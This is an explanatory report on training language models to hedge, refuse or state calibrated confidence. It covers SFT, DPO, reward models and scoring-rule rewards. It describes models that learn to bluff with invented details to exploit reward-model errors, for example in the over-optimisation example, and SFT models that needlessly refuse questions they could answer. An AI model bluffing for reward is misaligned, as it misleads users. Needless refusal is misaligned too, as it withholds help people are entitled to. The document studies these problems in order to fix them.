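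Goldberg (2023) makes a stronger version of the argument. He claims that for questions that draw on a model's memory, supervised training teaches the model to lie, so developers must use reinforcement learning, by which he means any training with an external score. He exempts tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the model has the facts in front of it. He also notes that memorising an unfamiliar answer would do no harm. The harm comes when the model generalises from the example, as developers normally want it to. His conclusion assumes that nobody knows what the model knows, but developers can find out roughly by asking it the same question many times.

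### Training on unfamiliar facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) used this kind of measurement to test the first half of the argument. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each factual question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if all 170 were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers, using datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

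The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model could reproduce the whole training set, they had done clear damage. A simple regression described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, and accuracy is in per cent. For a dataset split evenly between the two, learning the unknown half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy did fall by that amount, from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% at the end.

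The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known before. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the best-known questions fell from 95.6% at the best point in training to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. A finding by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), points to a different mechanism. They found that after a model learns new facts, the newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Either mechanism would produce confident mistakes, but only the first is the bluffing that Schulman described.

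Training on facts that the model got right with some sets of worked examples but not others gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts it knew perfectly. The gain came mainly on test questions of the same uncertain kind.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", again in an evenly split dataset. At the best point in training, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while correct answers fell from 43% to 36%. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. The experiments used only one model and short answers, so the exact figures may not apply to other models or longer answers.

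### Where the refusals go

The benefit of adding "I don't know" depends on which questions get it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, separated the number of refusals from their placement. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three versions:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model made more and more mistakes as test questions became less familiar.
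- With "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, it increasingly refused unfamiliar test questions and mostly answered familiar ones correctly.
- With the same number of refusals spread at random, it refused familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

Kang and colleagues explain this as a blind guess. A model that can't work out the right response to an unfamiliar question can still lower its loss by learning which responses usually go with unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice version, they arranged the data so that the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

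The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, with the reward in place of the demonstrated response. One reward gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or a refusal. Another gave the same scores for answers but 0 for a refusal. A random guess among four options scores ¼ · 2 − ¾ · 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than refusing under the first reward but worse than refusing under the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward guessed more and the model trained with the second refused more. Under the second reward, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if the chance p of being right satisfies 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means p must be above 60%.

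Reinforcement learning adapts to what the model knows without anyone measuring that knowledge beforehand, because training scores the model's own answers. Someone still has to check those answers, and the reward has to favour refusing over guessing when the model doesn't know the answer. A developer who has a reference answer for each question can check the model's answers during training, or check them beforehand and use the results to build demonstrations that match what the model knows.

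### A comparison with the same labels

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation with preference training on labels of this kind. The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but few other experiments have compared the methods this directly.

They started with about 87,600 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and sampled ten of the model's answers to each. A program checked whether each answer contained the reference answer, a test that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. If all ten answers were right, they labelled the question known and used one of those answers as the demonstration. Otherwise, they labelled it unknown and used a fixed refusal. Under this strict rule, a model that is right 90% of the time on a question would usually learn to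 refuse it, because it gets all ten answers right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

For SFT, Cheng and colleagues used these demonstrations for all the training questions. For preference training, they first fine-tuned the model on half of the questions, then sampled its responses to the other half and built pairs by rule. They ranked correct answers above refusals on known questions, and refusals above wrong answers on unknown ones. They used these pairs for DPO and to train a reward model for best-of-10 sampling and PPO. No people compared responses, so the experiment tests preference training against imitation when a program supplies the labels for both, but it doesn't show what human taste would add.

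They also tried a variant of SFT that pooled datasets from ten different thresholds and put a confidence level in each prompt, so that users could choose how cautious the model should be. The truthful rate is the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or refuses when the label is unknown:

| Method | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Correct refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
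|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 61.47% |
| SFT | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 69.92% |
| SFT with a confidence level | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 72.30% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 66.51% |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 67.95% |
| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 65.21% |

All percentages are shares of the whole test set, in which 45.05% of the TriviaQA questions were labelled "known" and 54.95% "unknown". A correct answer counts even if the question was labelled "unknown", since the model may have been right in, say, nine samples out of ten.

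Every kind of training beat prompting, but SFT made the model too cautious. It needlessly refused 19% of all questions, or 43% of those it knew the answers to. One possible reason is that demonstrations, unlike preference pairs, can't mark refusing a known question as the worse response.

DPO outperformed SFT only when a small SFT loss on the preferred responses was added to its training. Without that loss, DPO reached only 66.14%, slightly below prompting, because the model sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed refusal. Adding the loss fixed this. The 77.89% comes from the best of four weights for the loss. The other three gave between 75.55% and 76.68%, about one to two points above SFT.

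Cheng and colleagues also tested the opening thought experiment by training Llama on labels measured from other models of similar size. The truthful rate fell to 69.0% with labels from Mistral and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan, and Llama refused many more questions it could have answered. Those datasets also contained more refusals, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

### Better discrimination or greater willingness to answer?

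Moving from SFT to DPO raised correct answers by 10.7 points and lowered correct refusals by 7.6, for a net gain of 3.1. So the largest change was that the model answered more often. Its refusal rate on unknown questions fell from 84% to 70%.

Answering more often can raise an overcautious model's truthful rate even if the model gets no better at telling known questions from unknown ones. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from answering more often and how much from telling the questions apart better. The SFT model answered 57% of the known questions and 16% of the unknown ones. If its confidence follows one bell curve over the known questions and another over the unknown ones, with equal spread, the centres of the curves lie about 1.18 standard deviations apart. Under that assumption, lowering the model's confidence threshold until it answered 30% of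 the unknown questions, as the DPO model did, would lead it to answer about 74% of the known ones.

If the DPO model was right on every known question it answered, and as accurate as the SFT model on the unknown questions it answered, then it answered about 76% of the known questions. The difference is worth about 0.7 points of truthful rate. On this estimate, better discrimination accounts for about a quarter of DPO's gain and willingness to answer for the rest, but small changes in the assumptions can reduce discrimination's share to zero or raise it above half. By the same calculation, discrimination accounts for about half of best-of-10's gain and none of PPO's.

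Results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, also suggest that willingness to answer was the main factor. Cheng and colleagues did not train on these questions, and SFT beat DPO on them by 3.4 points. On TriviaQA, DPO had gained about 24 correct answers for every 100 questions the model could answer and lost about 14 correct refusals for every 100 it could not. At those rates, DPO beats SFT only if the model can answer more than about 37% of the questions. Llama could answer 45% on TriviaQA but only 25% on Natural Questions, where the same rates predict a loss of about 4.6 points. The larger share of questions that the model could not answer therefore explains most of the reversal.

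The truthful rate also counts a wrong answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, whereas OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer. The SFT model answered 6% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly, compared with about 11% for the DPO model by the estimate above. A developer who cares most about avoiding confident mistakes could reasonably prefer the SFT model on both sets of questions.

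### Building hedges from measured confidence

R-Tuning, a method by Zhang and colleagues, is an early example of matching demonstrations to the model's knowledge. It trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. Refusing is cruder than hedging, though, because it withholds answers that are probably right.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, applied the idea to hedges. They worked with Google's Gemini 1.0 models and built each demonstration in four steps:

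1. The model answers a question. Chaudhry and colleagues drew four samples per question.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is true or false. The probability of "true", divided by the total for "true" and "false", is the raw confidence.
3. A correction fitted to a small set of questions with known answers (2,000 for TriviaQA) maps the raw confidence to the observed share of right answers.
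4. A table based on a survey of how people interpret such phrases turns the number into words. A confidence of around 30%, for example, might become "it is unlikely".

A demonstration built this way can contain a wrong answer, as long as the hedge reflects how doubtful the answer is. Removing the wrong answers from the data made no significant difference. A model trained by imitation normally learns the errors in its demonstrations, but here the answers come from the model's own distribution, so it mainly learns the hedges attached to them.

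After SFT, the phrases were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and from AmbigQA, another set of short factual questions. This held for both model sizes and for models with and without earlier instruction training. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer, probably because a hedge at the end can depend on the answer the model has given.

The hedges are only as accurate as the confidence measurement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, Gemini's judgements of its own answers were poorly calibrated even after correction, and Chaudhry and colleagues left those questions out of the training. Their test converts phrases back into numbers with the same table that produced them, so it doesn't show how well individual readers would interpret the hedges. They didn't compare SFT with preference training, although they mention a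 related method by Band and colleagues that adds reinforcement learning after SFT.

The results with Mistral's and Baichuan's labels suggest that constructed data of this kind has to be rebuilt for every model. It may also go out of date during training. Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning changes which facts a model can produce, but the labels still describe the model as it was before training. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring fresh answers throughout training, as long as the scores are accurate. *TruthRL*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers, penalise wrong ones and treat "I don't know" as acceptable when the model is uncertain. It reduced wrong answers on several sets of questions.

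### Long answers and the reward model's own knowledge

Measuring confidence is fairly easy when a reply makes one claim, but a biography may make thirty, and the model may know only some of them. A suitable demonstration would have to keep the known claims and hedge or omit the rest, and Kang and colleagues point out that such responses can be expensive to collect. Training a reward model, by contrast, requires only a score for each response.

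They tested this on biographies and on plots of books and films. An automatic fact-checker scored sample responses, with +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, and they trained reward models on these scores because the fact-checker was too slow to use during reinforcement learning. One reward model learned from responses written by GPT-3.5. The other, which they call conservative, learned from responses written by Llama 2 7B, the model from which both reward models and the policies started. The table gives the average share of claims that were true:

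| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5 responses | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2 responses | 64% | 80% |

The reference texts weren't tailored to what Llama knew, so the table doesn't compare reward models with well-matched demonstrations. But it shows that changing the source of a reward model's training data can matter more than switching from SFT to reinforcement learning.

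A knowledge mismatch can also affect the reward model. GPT-3.5 had learned many facts that Llama had not, so its responses included true, highly scored claims that the reward model could not check. The reward model therefore learned to score unfamiliar claims highly in general, and the policy could earn those scores by inventing details. Llama's own claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so a second reward model, trained on Llama's responses, learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The policy trained against this reward model made far fewer false claims than the SFT model and at least as many true ones. Human labels could cause the same mismatch if labellers look up obscure claims and approve them, because the reward model cannot verify those claims.

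## How learned reward models can punish hedging

A reward model learns its labellers' preferences, which may include a preference for confident answers. Labellers can tell at once whether an answer sounds confident, but checking whether it is correct takes effort. If they pick the more confident answer whenever they can't tell which one is right, the reward model learns to score bluffs above honest hedges, and training a policy on its scores removes the hedges.

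### What labellers miss in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how well people spot mistakes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some responses authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked which responses contained factual errors, and had instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset more carefully themselves. The table gives the share of responses with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

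| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer real errors, but that doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them. The researchers' figures are imprecise because each is based on at most about 60 responses, and the researchers were checking their own hypothesis.

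Separate groups of crowdworkers rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence that people reward confidence, because good responses may simply sound more confident. When Hosking and colleagues instructed the model to be cautious, they also told it to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which can make a response less useful. Asked for a sloe gin recipe in this tone, one model explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

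### Hedges in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against hedging in four public preference datasets, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedging phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, labellers chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain responses somewhat more often than ones with expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain".

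A preference for plain statements is still enough to favour bluffing, because readers take plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. In a further experiment, hedges appeared only on wrong answers, and participants learned after each question whether they had decided well. They made the right choice in 97% of rounds. Hedges that labellers mark down can therefore help people decide when to rely on an answer.

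An important weakness of the dataset comparison is that Zhou and colleagues did not control for answer quality. Writers and models hedge more when they are unsure, so some hedged responses probably lost because they were wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a reward model can separate the effects of two features only if its training pairs contain them in different combinations. If hedges nearly always come with weak answers, the pairs can't show whether labellers disliked the hedging or the weakness, and the reward model may learn to penalise the hedge itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data through targeted changes to responses, which for hedging would mean comparing the same answer with and without a hedge.

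### Scores for the same answer at different confidence

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that was trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities with short responses built from 30 common phrases, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges means that labellers would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In fact, they chose the hedged response about 45% of the time if "9% less often" means a difference in percentage points, or 48% if it means a ratio. The reward model seems to have turned a slight preference into a near-certainty before any policy training began. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, though, since a few words about a capital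 city are very different from the long responses in the training data.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models score identical answers with different stated confidence. They took responses from RewardBench, a public test of reward models that consists of better and worse responses to the same prompts, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a stated confidence between 7 and 10 out of 10, and the other with a confidence between 0 and 3. Every reward model they tested tended to score the high-confidence copy higher, though by varying amounts. This happened for both good and bad responses, although it is reasonable only for good ones. The reward models also picked the worse response much more often when it had the high confidence score and the better response had the low one. Models trained with DPO had the same bias when used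 as implicit reward models.

The prompts in this test included an instruction that explained the confidence scale. Without it the bias was weaker but did not disappear.

Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned this directly from labellers. They may have learned to penalise verbal hedges and generalised that to low scores. They may also have treated "Confidence: 2" as something like a poor rating of the response. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

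All these measurements come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether the reward models and model judges of 2026 have the same bias. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) still calls the exploitation of reward model errors a bottleneck for this kind of training, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure hedging.

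### How a mild preference removes most hedges

Suppose that labellers pick the hedged version of an answer 40% of the time when all else is equal. The reward model then learns the score gap

r(hedged) − r(plain) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41

Training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−0.41/β) at the optimum of the penalised objective. With β = 0.1, this divides the odds by about 58. A model that hedges 20% of its answers has odds of 1 to 4 before training and about 1 to 231 afterwards, so its hedging rate falls to 0.4%. With β = 1, the rate would fall only to 14%.

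The bias in Zhou and colleagues' preference data is smaller, but the same calculation, again with β = 0.1, gives a large effect. If the whole 9% reflects a dislike of hedging, a hedging rate of 20% falls to about 4% with the 9% read as percentage points, or to about 9% with it read as a ratio.

The example assumes an equal penalty for hedging on every question. A model might begin by hedging 80% of its doubtful answers and 5% of its reliable ones. After training at β = 0.1, it hedges 6.5% of the doubtful answers and 0.1% of the reliable ones. It still hedges doubtful answers more often than reliable ones, but nearly all its doubtful answers now read as certain. A developer could cancel this equal penalty by adding 0.41 to the score of every hedged response. A real reward model's penalty probably varies with the wording and the question, so no single bonus would cancel it.

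### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training against a flawed reward model can first improve the policy and then make it worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Hahami and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained policies against one reward model and used a stronger one to stand in for human judgement. The two models' scores diverged as training went on.

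A small invented example shows how this happens. For a question that the model often gets wrong, suppose that it starts with a vague reply 70% of the time, a well-hedged reply 29% of the time and a bluff full of invented details 1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bluff 1.5. The penalised optimum then gives these results:

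| β | Vague | Well hedged | Bluff | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 51.4% | 2.9% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 23.0% | 70.4% | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 3.4% | 77.0% | 19.6% | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 16.3% | 83.7% | 1.42 | −0.67 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague replies with hedged ones, which the reward model correctly scores higher. The bluff is still too rare to matter. But because it scores higher than the hedged reply, each step multiplies its probability by a larger factor, and with enough optimization it becomes the most common reply. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the problem.

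One repair is to train several reward models and lower the score wherever they disagree. If their scores for a response follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hahami and colleagues derive the cautious score

μ − σ² / (2β)

Suppose that every reward model gives the hedged reply a score of 1, but their scores for the bluff average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. At β = 0.1, the bluff's cautious score is 1.5 − 0.16/0.2 = 0.7, so the hedged reply wins. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the bluff's cautious score is 1.45, and the bluff still wins.

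Disagreement between reward models therefore helps against errors that differ from one model to the next. It offers little protection when all the models have learned from the same labels to penalise hedging. Hahami and colleagues note that earlier experiments also found shared failures in groups of reward models.

### What training did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and asked them for a confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. They tested Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, commonsense questions, science, common misconceptions, counting and professional exams. The table shows Llama3-8B's average across the six tests when it answered without working through the problem first. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so at 0.5 the stated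 confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, the starting model | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M (reward model retrained on confidence pairs) | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C (reward adjusted for stated confidence) | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

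Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than it was after SFT, but for this model and way of answering, ECE fell on four of the six tests. Higher accuracy can explain the fall. When a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If that holds here, ordinary PPO raised average confidence slightly, from 94% to 95%, while accuracy rose by more.

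The damage was clearer when some training prompts asked for confidence, which let the reward model score it. ECE rose above the SFT level on five of the six tests. By the same calculation, average stated confidence reached 99.7%, so the model gave itself 10 out of 10 almost every time. This is consistent with the AUC of 0.51, because confidence that barely varies does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

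### Repairing the reward

PPO-M retrains the reward model on pairs of identical responses that differ only in stated confidence. The reward model is trained to score the more confident version higher if labellers preferred the original response, and the less confident version higher if they rejected it. Leng and colleagues generated these pairs automatically from existing preference datasets, so the method needs no new labels. But labellers' preferences only roughly track correctness. Both responses to a question may be right, or both wrong, and labellers may have preferred one for its tone. To reduce this problem, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in quality wherever the datasets supplied scores.

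PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining response, and computes

reward = r̂ + w · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

where r̂ is that score, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. A response that scores one point above average gains a point for full confidence and loses a point for zero confidence. For a response one point below average, the signs are reversed.

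This formula has two theoretical weaknesses. It compares scores across questions, although reward models learn only from differences between answers to the same question. The reward is also linear in stated confidence, so the stated confidence that earns the most reward is always 0 or 10.

Both repairs lowered ECE on all six tests compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy stayed about the same. But AUC was no better than after SFT, except for a 0.01 difference with PPO-M. The repairs made Llama3-8B less overconfident overall without making its confidence much more informative. With PPO-C, increasing w improved calibration but slightly lowered scores on two general instruction-following tests.

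Confidence pairs had a stronger effect in DPO. Leng and colleagues continued training a Mistral-7B model, already trained with DPO, using a loss that included the pairs. Average ECE over the same six tests fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.61. As a control, they trained the same model on the same responses without the confidence statements. This lowered ECE to 0.32 but did not raise AUC, so about half of the ECE improvement came from the extra data, while the AUC improvement depended on the confidence pairs.

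Another fix is to change which response counts as better. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) builds preference pairs from a game in which a speaker model answers a trivia question and a simulated listener decides whether to accept the answer. The pairs depend on both whether the answer is right and whether the listener accepts it, so training can favour right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. A confident tone then helps only when the answer is right.

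After training in this way on TriviaQA, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B were all better calibrated as judged by a simulated listener, with a clearer difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. They also declined to answer more often, and became much more truthful on TruthfulQA, which they had not trained on. However, human readers may not interpret the hedges in the same way as the simulated listener.

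### A fault in the labels or in the method?

LACIE trains on preferences and still improves calibration, so learning from comparisons doesn't have to punish hedging. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that human labels are part of the problem, because people who miss errors in confident text can't penalise those errors. A model trained to imitate the labellers' preferred responses would inherit the same bias.

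How much a bias in the labels matters depends on the training method. If the model hedges 20% of the time and the developer samples two responses per question, 4% of the pairs contain two hedged responses and 32% contain one. When labellers choose the hedged answer in 40% of the mixed pairs, 4% + 0.4 · 32% = 16.8% of the chosen responses hedge. A policy trained on these responses with SFT would hedge about 17% of the time, whereas training against a reward model with β = 0.1 reduces hedging to 0.4%. The labellers' preferences are the same in both cases, but the second method optimises for them more strongly. A larger β would preserve more of the hedging but would also weaken the improvements the developer wants.

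Reward models can add errors that were not in the labellers' judgements. The OpenAssistant model penalised hedging much more than the labellers' choices implied, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models preferred responses with high confidence scores, even though labellers had probably never compared such scores. Better labels on ordinary responses might not remove these errors, which is a reason to include pairs that differ only in confidence.

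Showing labellers the correct answer should help more than asking them to look it up, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed many errors despite being told to do so. However, none of these studies measured the effect of supplying the answer, and it would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the model's answer about the Clifton Suspension Bridge has a 60% chance of being right, and informed labellers compare plain and hedged versions of it. They prefer the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong, so the hedged version wins 40% of the time. A reward model that can't tell which answers are right learns a gap of −0.41, the same gap it learned from labellers who mildly disliked hedging, and strong optimisation again removes the hedges.

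Every label in this example is correct, but the labels don't record how much better one response is than the other, a limit Schulman acknowledged in OpenAI's rankings. Such comparisons favour hedging only when an answer is more likely wrong than right, even if a confident mistake does far more harm than a needless hedge. A developer who wants the model to hedge when its answer is less than 80% likely to be right has to put the relative harm of those two errors into the reward.

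## Rewarding stated confidence by whether the answer was right

For questions with known answers, a developer can reward stated confidence without having labellers write demonstrations or compare replies. The model answers and says how sure it is, a program checks the answer against a reference, and a formula computes a reward from the result and the stated confidence. The model therefore doesn't learn labellers' preference for confident prose. But the developer has to choose the formula carefully, because the most obvious one encourages bluffing.

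### Why a right-or-wrong reward gives no reason to hedge

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whether it writes "It opened in 1864" or "I think it opened in 1864". Declining to answer gets 0, so even a wild guess does at least as well on average.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they asked the trained model for its confidence, its ECE was 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUC was 0.50. A model that always claimed to be certain would get the same figures. On six other sets of questions, it got 46% wrong and had an ECE of 0.46.

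### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score, named after a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the simplest to work with. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

−(q − a)²

Suppose that the answer has a chance p of being right. The average penalty is then

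p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the penalties are:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
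| 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.2725 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.6325 |

When the answer is right, bluffing with a stated confidence of 0.95 scores far better than honestly stating 0.3. Bluffing scores worse on average because the answer is wrong seven times in ten. The model therefore learns little from one question. It has to learn over thousands of questions which kinds it usually gets right, and state its confidence accordingly.

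The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the distance between q and a, its average at p = 0.3 would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when the stated confidence q is zero.

The logarithmic score is another proper rule. If the stated confidence is q, the reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. When the true probability of being right is p = 0.3, an honest statement of 0.3 scores −0.61 on average and a bluff of 0.95 scores −2.11. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches certainty.

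### Keeping the answers good

A scoring rule on its own has a loophole. A model that gives an absurd answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and pays no penalty. Damani and colleagues close it by adding the right-or-wrong reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that confidence honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. For the bridge question, 1864 has a 60% chance of being right and gets an average reward of 0.36, while an absurd year gets 0. The model therefore gains by giving its best answer and stating its confidence in it honestly.

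The same sum fails with the logarithmic score. An honest answer of 1864 would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the absurd year would earn. A larger bonus for right answers would fix this case but not every case, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score safely by separating the answer from the confidence. The model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows.

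### Results on short answers

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, and for two-thirds of these they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer. As a supervised baseline, they took the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward and trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

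| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The scoring rule barely reduced accuracy and accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's ECE rose only to 0.09 when it had to skip the discussion of its doubts. Adding such a discussion to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered that model's ECE only to 0.34.

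The classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. On mathematics, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUC, at 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR caught up when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, discussed the weaknesses of a solution. But accuracy on unrelated questions was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. They suspect that the short fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

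Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-3-8B. They trained it on TriviaQA to state a whole number from 0 to 10 after each answer, and compared it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and learns from labels of right and wrong. Neither method had trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, or CommonsenseQA:

| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | AUC | MedQA: ECE | AUC | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUC |
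|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.448 | 0.508 | 0.282 | 0.543 |
| Probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 0.210 | 0.551 | 0.482 | 0.537 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 0.115 | 0.665 | 0.293 | 0.639 |

Accuracy hardly changed, as intended. On TriviaQA, the probe had the lower ECE for all five models tested, and reinforcement learning had the higher AUC for four. The comparison is rough for Qwen-2.5-3B because the two methods scored rather different answers: 25% of the probe's were right, against 42% of reinforcement learning's.

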